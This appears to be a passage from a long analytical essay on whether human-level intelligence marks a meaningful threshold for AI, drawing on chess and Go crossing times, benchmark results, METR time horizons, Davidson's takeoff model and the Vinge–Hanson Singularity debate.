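| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | – | High professional level only | About 20 |
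| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are less exact than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) bases its starting point on a graph by Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it. The paper sets the end point at 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall.

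In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games against the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 and won the title only because illness forced him to withdraw. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls the data for this game somewhat unreliable.

The chess ratings also suggest that programs passed the best humans at about the same pace as they had approached them. The best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3558 by 2020, or 47 points a year. Ratings of people and of programs come from different lists and are not strictly comparable.

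Progress in Go was less steady. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AI took over thirty years to cross the human range, but the last part was very fast. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Scott Alexander once used this jump as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but he wrote in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that the longer histories had made him doubt it.

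### Why the times differ so much

Progress in chess and in image recognition followed nearly opposite patterns. The first complete chess program played about as well as a human beginner, so programs entered the human range almost immediately, then took half a century to move beyond it. Image recognition took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

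One of Alexander's suggestions fits this contrast well. Human brains evolved for tasks such as seeing, so even an untrained person is good at recognising pictures, and the human range starts high. Brains didn't evolve to play chess, and he compares the chess beginner to a child with a powerful gaming computer that runs only Minecraft, who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator is very slow even though the computer is fast. Beginners may therefore play chess almost as badly as anyone can, which leaves a wide gap between them and the champion. Alexander saw driving as a problem for this explanation. It uses abilities the brain is built for, but in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

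The end points of the human range also differ. The top of the chess range is the strongest player in the world, but hardly anyone labels photographs competitively. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses five volunteers as beginners, and their median score was 81% of images correct. Its top human is one annotator who had practised the categories and made errors on 5.1% of images. A program reached an error rate of 4.5% in 2015. But the annotator had labelled only 1,500 images, so the human figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, nearly twice the program's lead. A person who trained as hard as a chess champion might have stayed ahead of programs for longer.

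The crossing time depends on the computers available and on when researchers find a suitable method, as well as on how far apart beginners and champions are. A reader commenting under Alexander's post points out that early chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. Each extra move multiplies the number of positions, so exponential growth in computing power produced only a steady increase in depth. People dismiss most possible moves at a glance. AlphaGo also learned to ignore unpromising moves, which helps explain its leap.

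Another reader noted that people only hold contests between humans and machines where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets. This selects for slow crossings, since a task where machines went from useless to unbeatable in a year or two would leave little time for contests. Most of the AI Impacts cases are board games, and the group had not examined arithmetic. So the histories show that machines don't always cross the human range quickly, but they don't establish how long a typical crossing takes.

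### A band that is both narrow and wide

Whether the human range is narrow also depends on the scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that even if people agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, it would still be unclear how to put numbers on the differences. The chess ratings in Thorstad's evidence illustrate this, since a 400-point lead on the Elo scale means ten times the strength, or odds of ten to one. The table shows the same improvement on three scales, for a program that keeps playing an opponent rated 2000.

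| Program's rating | Odds in its favour | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 3200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but if each step takes the same time, progress is linear in the first column, exponential in the second and nearly at a standstill in the third.

The choice of scale greatly changes how much of it humans cover. Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record by 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. In rating points, humans cover three-quarters of the distance from the beginner to the program. In strength, the program is about 49 times as strong as the best human on record, so all humans fit into the lowest 2% of the scale. Hofstadter's and Yudkowsky's pictures both represent these ratings accurately.

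Comparisons with animals have the same problem. Alexander cites a measure of brain size relative to body size on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human when measured by ratio (fivefold against threefold), but smaller when measured by subtraction (2 points against 5).

Some facts stay the same when the scale changes. Machines took 49 years to get from beginner to champion in chess whichever column one reads, which makes crossing times better evidence than diagrams. Ord identifies singularities as another example. Suppose A is one measure of ability and B is its logarithm. If A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, then B grows linearly, with dB/dt = k. But if A passes every limit by a certain date, B does too, so both have a singularity. This holds for any two measures that each grow without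 bound whenever the other does. It fails for a measure with a maximum, such as the expected score, which can't exceed 100%.

Tasks can also have real ceilings. By 2007, researchers had worked out how to guarantee at least a draw in draughts from the opening position. No player could do better than that against a perfect opponent, though a stronger player might win more often against weak ones. AI Impacts knew of no particular upper bound in chess.

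### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

More recent systems have improved much faster on some tests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like environments whose rules and goals a player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

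On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The lower score is the like-for-like figure because the foundation used its standard harness. For the higher score, it used one with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Whether Astra had reached human level on this test therefore depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system. Counting it isn't obviously unfair, since people are allowed to take notes, but the lower score is the better guide to how much the models themselves improved between March and September.

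The other example is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two tests differed slightly, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in between.

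Human level is hard to locate on a test like this. A typical adult would score zero, and a specialist might solve a problem in her own field but few of the others. A system can go from scoring below every specialist to scoring above any single mathematician without matching a recognisable kind of person in between.

These rises took 6 and 14 months, compared with decades in the board games, but the figures measure different things, so they are weaker evidence for the narrow band than they seem. AI Impacts measures from when a machine plays like a beginner, whereas the time for a benchmark is measured from its publication. Designers choose problems that current systems fail, so the first scores are low even though the abilities needed may already be well developed. Developers also try to do well on famous tests. Benchmark scores can therefore rise quickly even if the underlying ability has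 been growing for years.

### An uneven profile

Systems of the same period can solve problems that defeat most mathematicians, but they still fail at some things that people do routinely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, covers models available to the public. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

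Training methods explain part of this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. No program can check whether a research direction was well chosen, and it may take years to find out. Ord suspects that performance could level off on tasks without checkable rewards. If so, even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that outperforms people on every task.

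Alexander had noticed the same unevenness in self-driving cars. They were already better than people at reacting quickly and not getting lost, but worse at coping with ice or animals on the road. He suggested that a machine that seems to be within the human range may be superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others. A system that far exceeds people in five abilities and falls far short in five others could have a human-level average without being at human level in any of them.

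Machine ability is uneven, so machines reach human level at a different date for every task. According to AI Impacts, they reached the top human level in draughts in 1994, chess in 2006, image recognition in 2015 and Go in 2017, a spread of 23 years across four narrow tasks. They had not reached it in designing useful AI tests by late 2026. The date of human-level AI could mean the first of these dates, the date when average ability across tasks reaches human level, or the date when the last important ability does. People who agree about what every system can do may therefore disagree about whether human-level AI has already arrived or is twenty years away.

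The standard for intelligence also changes. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts Hofstadter's argument that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines acquire an ability that once seemed uniquely human. Chess, for example, was treated as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Vanity may explain some of this, but people also learned that a machine could beat Kasparov without being able to do much else, which they had not expected.

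### Attempts to fix a definition

One way to keep the standard from moving is to define it in advance. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do most of what people can. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system's level on narrow tasks can differ from its general level. The paper placed ChatGPT at the lowest general level, "emerging AGI".

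The ladder replaces one vague threshold with several clear ones and specifies which people the machine has to match. It doesn't settle which tasks count, because Morris and colleagues left building a full test to later work.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It weights ten broad abilities at 10% each, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, all taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

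The zero for memory matters more than its 10% weight suggests. A system with full marks in everything else would score 90%, but a person who could not remember anything from one day to the next would be unable to hold most jobs. The theory behind the ten abilities comes from human test results, in which people who do well in one area tend to do well in others. Chalmers left open how strongly such abilities correlate in machines, and results since then suggest that they correlate much less than in people.

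Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the concept of general intelligence. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think of it as general only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite mind can handle every possible problem, he argued, but a brain can be general in the sense that it can learn a very wide range of things.

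LeCun's argument resembles Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem and has a similar answer. Comparing machines with people makes sense even if people aren't good at every conceivable problem, because we can list the work people do and ask how much of it a machine can do equally well. LeCun himself expects machines to surpass people in every domain eventually, so he objects more to the name than to the possibility of such machines. But he is right that "general" suggests a natural boundary, which a list of human jobs doesn't provide.

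### What a time horizon measures

Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take skilled people rather than on percentiles or lists of abilities. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success on a task to the logarithm of that time, then finds the time at which the chance falls to 50%. METR estimated the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May 2026, it estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not make reliable estimates above that with its tasks.

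A 12-hour horizon means that a model has even odds of completing a certain kind of self-contained computer task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, not that it can replace a person for 12 hours. Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Suppose a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate, on average once every m hours of human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then e^(−t/m), and its 50% horizon is about 0.69m. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If errors disappeared, the horizon would become infinite, but the success rate would only rise to 100%.

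An infinite horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, whatever their length, but not unlimited intelligence. The model might still be unable to learn from experience or have original ideas, and another system might solve far harder problems with less computing power. Ord calls this kind of infinity a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured and disappears on another scale.

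The measured horizons also have large errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler tested how much they depend on the human completion times. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times are systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours might really be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more able people, a possible bias that remains untested.

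Some doublings of the time horizon can be harder than others, even if the doubling time is reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If horizons kept doubling at the same rate after they passed 30 minutes, the underlying ability must have been improving faster than before, which is evidence against the suspicion that steady doubling hides a slowdown.

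METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, while judgement lags behind coding.

Ramez Naam thinks the gap between such tests and ordinary work is already large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tests with a clear pass or fail select for tidy tasks, and it cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, he finds, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Requiring 80% success rather than 50% would cut the horizon to about a third, assuming a constant error rate, but would not slow its growth. But METR's horizons had recently been doubling about every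 four months, so Naam's evidence for a slowdown is roughly one late doubling.

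## What changes when machines reach human level

Machines reach human level at different times for different tasks, so there is no obvious moment when a particular change should happen. A boundary could still exist if some important process changed once machines could do what people do. For example, machines might replace researchers, run out of human examples to learn from, begin to accumulate knowledge as human cultures do, or become too intelligent for people to predict.

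### The last tasks to automate

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over half of the work and does it 100 times faster. The AI's half now takes half a day, but people still need 50 days for theirs, so the project goes only about twice as fast. In general, if AI does a share s of the work k times faster, the overall speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table compares an AI that works 100 times faster with one that finishes its share instantly.

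| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed, AI 100 times faster | Overall speed, AI instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 1,000 times |
| 100% | 100 times | no limit |

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating 99% of the work in a research project makes the project about 50 times as fast, and automating the last 1% doubles that speed. Most of the change therefore comes near full automation, not when AI reaches average human ability. An AI that matched an average adult at everything could not do most of the research at a leading AI company. To automate all of it, AI must match professional researchers at every necessary task, including the one it masters last. Because machine abilities are so uneven, that could be long after machines surpass researchers at most of the work.

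The formula assumes that every task remains necessary, but a company could reorganise its research to need less of what only people can do. For example, if AI were poor at judging which ideas are promising, the company might let it test many more ideas. The speedup would then come earlier than the table suggests.

Some of a research project's time goes to things other than human work, such as waiting for a training run to finish. Full automation is therefore a sharp boundary only if human labour is the last constraint on research.

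### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the human baseline as the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in developed countries. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, quotes his definition of the crossover as the point after which a system's improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by others' work on it. A machine could be far above the baseline in most respects and still depend on its developers for nearly all of its improvement.

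The word "mainly" is ambiguous. It could mean that more than half of the progress would not happen without AI. In the example above, this is true once AI does about half of the work and research goes twice as fast. Or it could mean that AI's part of the work takes longer than the human part, which happens only when AI does about 99% of the work. METR roughly estimates that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as before, so around 40% of the company's progress would depend on AI. That is close to a crossover in the first, weaker sense, although people still direct the research.

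Bostrom was also thinking of a single project that outgrows its dependence on the rest of the world, which is much harder. *Superintelligence 6* objects that a promising project may attract more effort and still be a far smaller source of useful ideas and tools than the whole world. It also complains that Bostrom never quantifies where the crossover lies. The crossover can also move, because better tools make outside developers more productive, so the system has to contribute more to outweigh them.

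Nothing in the growth equations changes abruptly when AI's share of the work passes one half. The crossover marks the point where AI deserves most of the credit for progress, but we can infer little from it about how fast progress is.

### From 20% to 100% of tasks

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to use the AI and could adapt to it within a year. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does these tasks.

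Davidson estimates the time between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the more capable AI. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows, which depends on spending, better chips and better algorithms. A simple version of the model, in which AI gives no help with research, produces an estimate of about eight years. The full model, in which AI speeds up its own development, produces an estimate of about five.

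Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. The median time was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. For tasks in AI research and development alone, the median was 4.3 years. It was longer because these tasks may be easier to automate, so the measured period starts earlier, when AI is not yet speeding up progress much.

His model treats bottlenecks less strictly than Amdahl's law. When AI takes over half of the tasks, people can move to the other half and double what they produce there. Abundant AI work can also make up for some of the scarce human work, so output rises by a factor of 2 to 8. At 75% automation, the factor is 4 to about 60.

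Progress still speeds up most near the end. The table gives the median doubling times from the simulations.

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Software efficiency doubles in | Computing power per dollar doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
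| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

In Davidson's model, the doubling time for software falls by only six months between ten and five years before full automation. Between two years and one year before, it falls from over a year to about ten weeks. Davidson thinks the model's projected growth in world output is too fast, because the model ignores delays in putting AI to use.

He expects superintelligence less than a year after AI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional. By then AI would have increased the effort on software research more than tenfold, so the next doubling might take a month or less. He notes that slow experiments, long training runs or harder research problems could prevent this. In his model, capability grows continuously through the human range, and he gives only about a 6% chance of a sudden jump in that range equal to more than ten years of earlier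 progress.

Claude led 26% of AI research at Anthropic in 2026, under human supervision. Davidson's starting point is 20%, but his definition requires AI that could replace the people, so that point may not have been reached yet. If Claude's share did count, his median would put full automation of this research around the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd's projection from the company's own data suggests that full automation could be close by the end of 2027.

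### Learning from people and learning from experience

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. If it could only imitate, it would have no examples better than the best human work, and its progress might slow near human level.

An experiment with Go shows how a program can get past human level. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained one neural network to predict the moves of expert players and another, AlphaGo Zero, entirely through games against itself. The first network predicted expert moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of training.

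AlphaGo Zero's network suggests promising moves, and a search program looks ahead from them to find better ones. Training then adjusts the network to choose the moves the search selected, so the next search starts from a better network. The final version had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The network could therefore always learn from play stronger than its own, without moves supplied by humans.

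Even a model trained only to imitate people can exceed their level. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at a level of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than any one player's choice. But the advantage is limited, because a majority cannot correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no clear gain.

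Yudkowsky has argued that predicting text can require more intelligence than writing it. A scientist who reports the result of an experiment only has to write down what happened. A model that predicts the result before reading it needs to understand the subject better than the scientist did. This shows that the training goal has no ceiling at human level, but not that training will get a model much beyond that level. A model could also score fairly well by learning what results usually look like.

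In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that AI systems learn instead from long periods of acting in the world, with rewards based on measured outcomes such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They argue that developers have nearly used up the most valuable human data, and that such data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

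AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, but it may take years to find out whether a system's advice to patients worked. Until then, the system has to rely largely on human examples and judgement.

Progress in AI systems that learn by imitating people could slow near the level of the best human examples in subjects where feedback is slow or ambiguous. In subjects where a program can check the answer, developers already have a way past this level. Where progress slows therefore depends more on how hard it is to get clear feedback than on how intelligent people are.

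### Apes, humans and accumulated culture

A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet people have travelled to the Moon while chimpanzees still use simple tools. Yudkowsky infers that moderate improvements in a mind can produce enormous gains in ability, and that machines might make a similar leap. He and the economist Robin Hanson argued about such leaps in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

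In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano interprets the comparison between humans and chimpanzees differently. He argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a few simple changes could make their descendants far better at it. Humans have a much smaller advantage at the things evolution did select chimpanzees for. AI developers, however, try to make every generation of systems useful, so Christiano expects them to find the valuable improvements gradually, with no sudden leap at human level.

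Christiano's argument works best for abilities that developers measure and sell. They could still neglect an important ability for years because no benchmark tests it or because nobody knows how to train it. Davidson agrees with Christiano that progress will probably be continuous, but thinks it could still be very fast.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people succeed mainly through culture, by learning from one another and so inheriting tools and skills that no individual could invent in a lifetime. Part of his evidence comes from a study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on problems about space, quantity and causes, with about 68% correct. On social tasks, which included learning from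 others, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third.

A small difference in how much two species pass on from one generation to the next could lead to a large difference in how many skills they have. Suppose each generation discovers five new skills and passes on a fixed share of what it knows. The number of skills settles where each generation loses as many as it discovers. If 90% are passed on, it settles at 50 skills, and if 99% are passed on, it settles at 500. If nothing is lost, the number grows without limit. The same arithmetic applies in the automation table, where the small part left over determines the total.

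Henrich adds that once there was enough worth learning, natural selection favoured brains that were better at learning, and these could maintain a larger culture. He also cites Tasmania, where people apparently lost several technologies after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Some archaeologists dispute this explanation. If Henrich is broadly right, the step from ape to human is poor evidence that a somewhat better brain is enough for a leap, because the larger brain came with thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge.

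Machines learn much of human culture from training data, and a developer can copy a trained model perfectly, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. But current models retain little from the tasks they perform, and people still decide which lessons go into the next training run.

Machines would pass a similar threshold if they could learn from their own work and share the results with every copy, without people selecting what to keep. They would need to learn reliably, but they would not need average human ability at everything else. The change might be less dramatic than the one in human evolution, because knowledge already accumulates when developers collect what models produce and use it in training. After the change, it would accumulate faster and depend less on people.

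### Vinge's wall and Hanson's replies

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". In the 1997 interview that More reproduces, he explained the idea by saying that Mark Twain, if brought to 1997, would understand the modern world after a day or two of explanation, but a goldfish never would. Vinge thought people would be in the goldfish's position after the Singularity.

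Vinge thought superhuman minds might differ from human ones in kind. He imagined that they could copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit a problem. Ideas about good and evil that assume separate, lasting individuals might then no longer apply.

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on this claim for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on a mailing list. Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison, arguing that a goldfish doesn't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all. Since people think abstractly and have sciences of mind that apply to very different kinds of thinker, he argued, they should be able to understand a greater mind at least in general terms.

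Others argued that some things would remain predictable. Nick Bostrom expected competing superintelligences to follow economic rationality, and thought people could predict a good deal about them from the goals people had given them. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that a useful prediction only has to identify some outcomes as more likely than others. For instance, if relativity is correct, even a superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light.

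In a post collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney argued that even insects predict people in the respects that matter to the insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice live on people without understanding anything about them. He suggested that people might still be able to draw similarly simple conclusions about future minds, such as Hanson's conclusion from natural selection that minds better at surviving and multiplying will become more common, whatever else they are like.

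Selection and competition constrain behaviour only where there are several competitors. If one system controlled everything, it would face no penalty for inefficiency, and its goals would matter much more than economics. Bostrom suspected there might not be several independent agents. Physical limits would still apply, but they rule out too few possibilities for people to learn much about their own prospects.

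Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. He fell back on the weaker claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier progress. He also found it plausible that the conscious part of such a mind might not be much deeper than a human's, and might rely on extraordinarily good intuition from the rest of the system.

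Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, largely accepted this milder claim but questioned the timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of progress could produce a world hard for us to imagine. Vinge, however, expected something comparable within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson understood the argument for this to be that faster processors mean faster progress. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the last century without speeding up progress much.

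Finney answered that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic supports him, because even very fast machines add little while people still do half the work. Hanson's facts are therefore weak evidence about what would happen once machines did all of it, though they do show that faster computers alone are not enough. The debate ended unresolved. Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden transition, and the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because software would become too complex to manage. Hanson gave up on a focused discussion, concluding that Vinge's concept amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

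Hanson later made the kind of forecast that Vinge's wall would rule out. Econlib (2008) quotes an article in which he compares the next great change with the farming and industrial revolutions. He calculated that if growth sped up by 60 to 250 times, as it did then, the world economy would soon double every week to month instead of every 15 years. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. According to Hanson, his last draft said only that such a change "may" come, but the published version said he expected it. Vinge praised the article's "spectacular insights" but thought that some weirdness had leaked into it anyway.

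The forecast of rapid growth relies on only two earlier transitions, and human labour was essential to both. It includes a growth rate but not who would benefit, and we probably can't learn more than that from this kind of reasoning. A chess player can be confident of losing to a much stronger program without knowing which moves it will make, and economists might likewise predict rapid growth without knowing what anyone would produce.

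Hanson (1998) argued in *Re: The Singularity* that, at any date, forecasting is harder the further ahead one looks. If progress became ten times faster, someone who can currently see ten years ahead would see only one. Accelerating progress would keep shortening that range, but it would create a date beyond which prediction is impossible only if the acceleration had no limit.

### Where the boundaries lie

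None of these boundaries is at the ability of an average person. The best candidate is full automation of AI research. Removing the last human tasks could multiply the speed of progress, unless experiments and chips were already the main constraint. Another plausible threshold is the point where machines can accumulate knowledge by learning from their own work and sharing what they learn. Imitating people probably limits machines only in subjects where feedback is slow or unreliable. Wherever machines were much better than people, people could no longer foresee the machines' particular decisions, but Vinge's wall is not a general limit on prediction.

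Machines could cross these thresholds in different orders. Learning on the job may be one of the last abilities that AI needs to replace researchers, in which case machines would cross the threshold for accumulating knowledge before full automation, and doing so would help bring full automation about. But if a company automated its research with systems that still needed periodic retraining, those systems might then work out how to make their successors learn continuously.

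## Whether a discovery could require more than human intellect

If machines take over research, they might make the same discoveries that people would have made, only sooner. They might also make some that people could never have made, as Vinge expected of minds that differ from ours in kind. A discovery could "require" more than human intellect in at least four senses:

- People can't form the concepts it uses, however well anyone teaches them.
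- People can follow each step of the reasoning, but it is too long, or has too many interacting parts, for anyone to hold in mind.
- People would recognise the answer if they saw it, but finding it would take too long.
- People can reach the answer and have good reason to trust it, but they can't understand why it is true.

Time, paper and computers help with long reasoning and long searches, but they would not help anyone who could not form the necessary concepts. The claim about concepts is therefore the boldest of the four.

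### Concepts out of reach

Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind differs in more than speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. The thousand years would take about nine hours at a million times normal speed, and the dog would presumably be no closer to understanding algebra. Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

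The example shows that speed is useless to a mind that can't build on what it learns. A dog can't write down what it has worked out or tell other dogs, whereas people can do both, and a thousand years of human life did add up to a great deal. So the gap between dogs and people is poor evidence of a similar gap above people. Vinge admitted it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

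In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the concept of an electron, though electrons are still real. A mind closed to a theory may still notice that something needs explaining. For example, a mind that could only form ideas copied from its perceptions would never arrive at the concept of atoms, but it might be puzzled forever by the behaviour of matter.

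McGinn thinks human intellect can't explain consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains why it produces experience, but he argues that people can't discover that property by introspection, which shows them their conscious states but not how those states depend on the brain. He also argues that a full theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and that anyone who understood the theory would know what that experience is like. Humans can't know this, so he concludes that they can't understand the theory.

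The argument from bats assumes that nobody can understand a theory of an experience without being able to have or imagine the experience. That is doubtful, since a person born blind can learn a good deal about how colour vision works. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object more generally that McGinn's arguments show only that we would have trouble grasping a true theory of consciousness intuitively, not that the theory is inaccessible to us, as he set out to show. People might write down the right theory, test it and use it, and still find it baffling, which is how many physicists would describe quantum mechanics.

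The linguist Noam Chomsky argues on more general grounds that human understanding has limits. He distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014), he notes that no amount of training enables rats to run a maze based on prime numbers, because they lack the concept. The genes that let a human body grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he thinks anyone who accepts modern biology should expect minds to have limits for the same reason. A mystery for one species may be easy for another, so a differently built intelligence might wonder why humans can't answer questions it finds simple.

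This is a good reason to think that human thought has some limits, but it doesn't show where they are or whether science will ever reach them. Chomsky also mentions that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees by using instruments. So lacking a natural ability doesn't always prevent people from achieving the same result.

### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can explain anything that can be explained. Physics Today's review describes the book's theme as the unlimited problem-solving ability of reason.

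Deutsch bases part of this claim on the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, provided it has enough time and memory. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he argues that such a machine could in principle imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as anyone likes. He applied the idea to human understanding in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

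1. The brain is a universal computer, so it differs from other computers only in speed and memory.
2. People can add speed and memory, using whatever technology made the other computer faster.
3. If understanding some concept took a special kind of brain tissue, that tissue would itself be doing computation, and an artificial device could do the same job.
4. People can therefore reach the same explanations as any other being.

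He was replying to the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might comprehend something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes.
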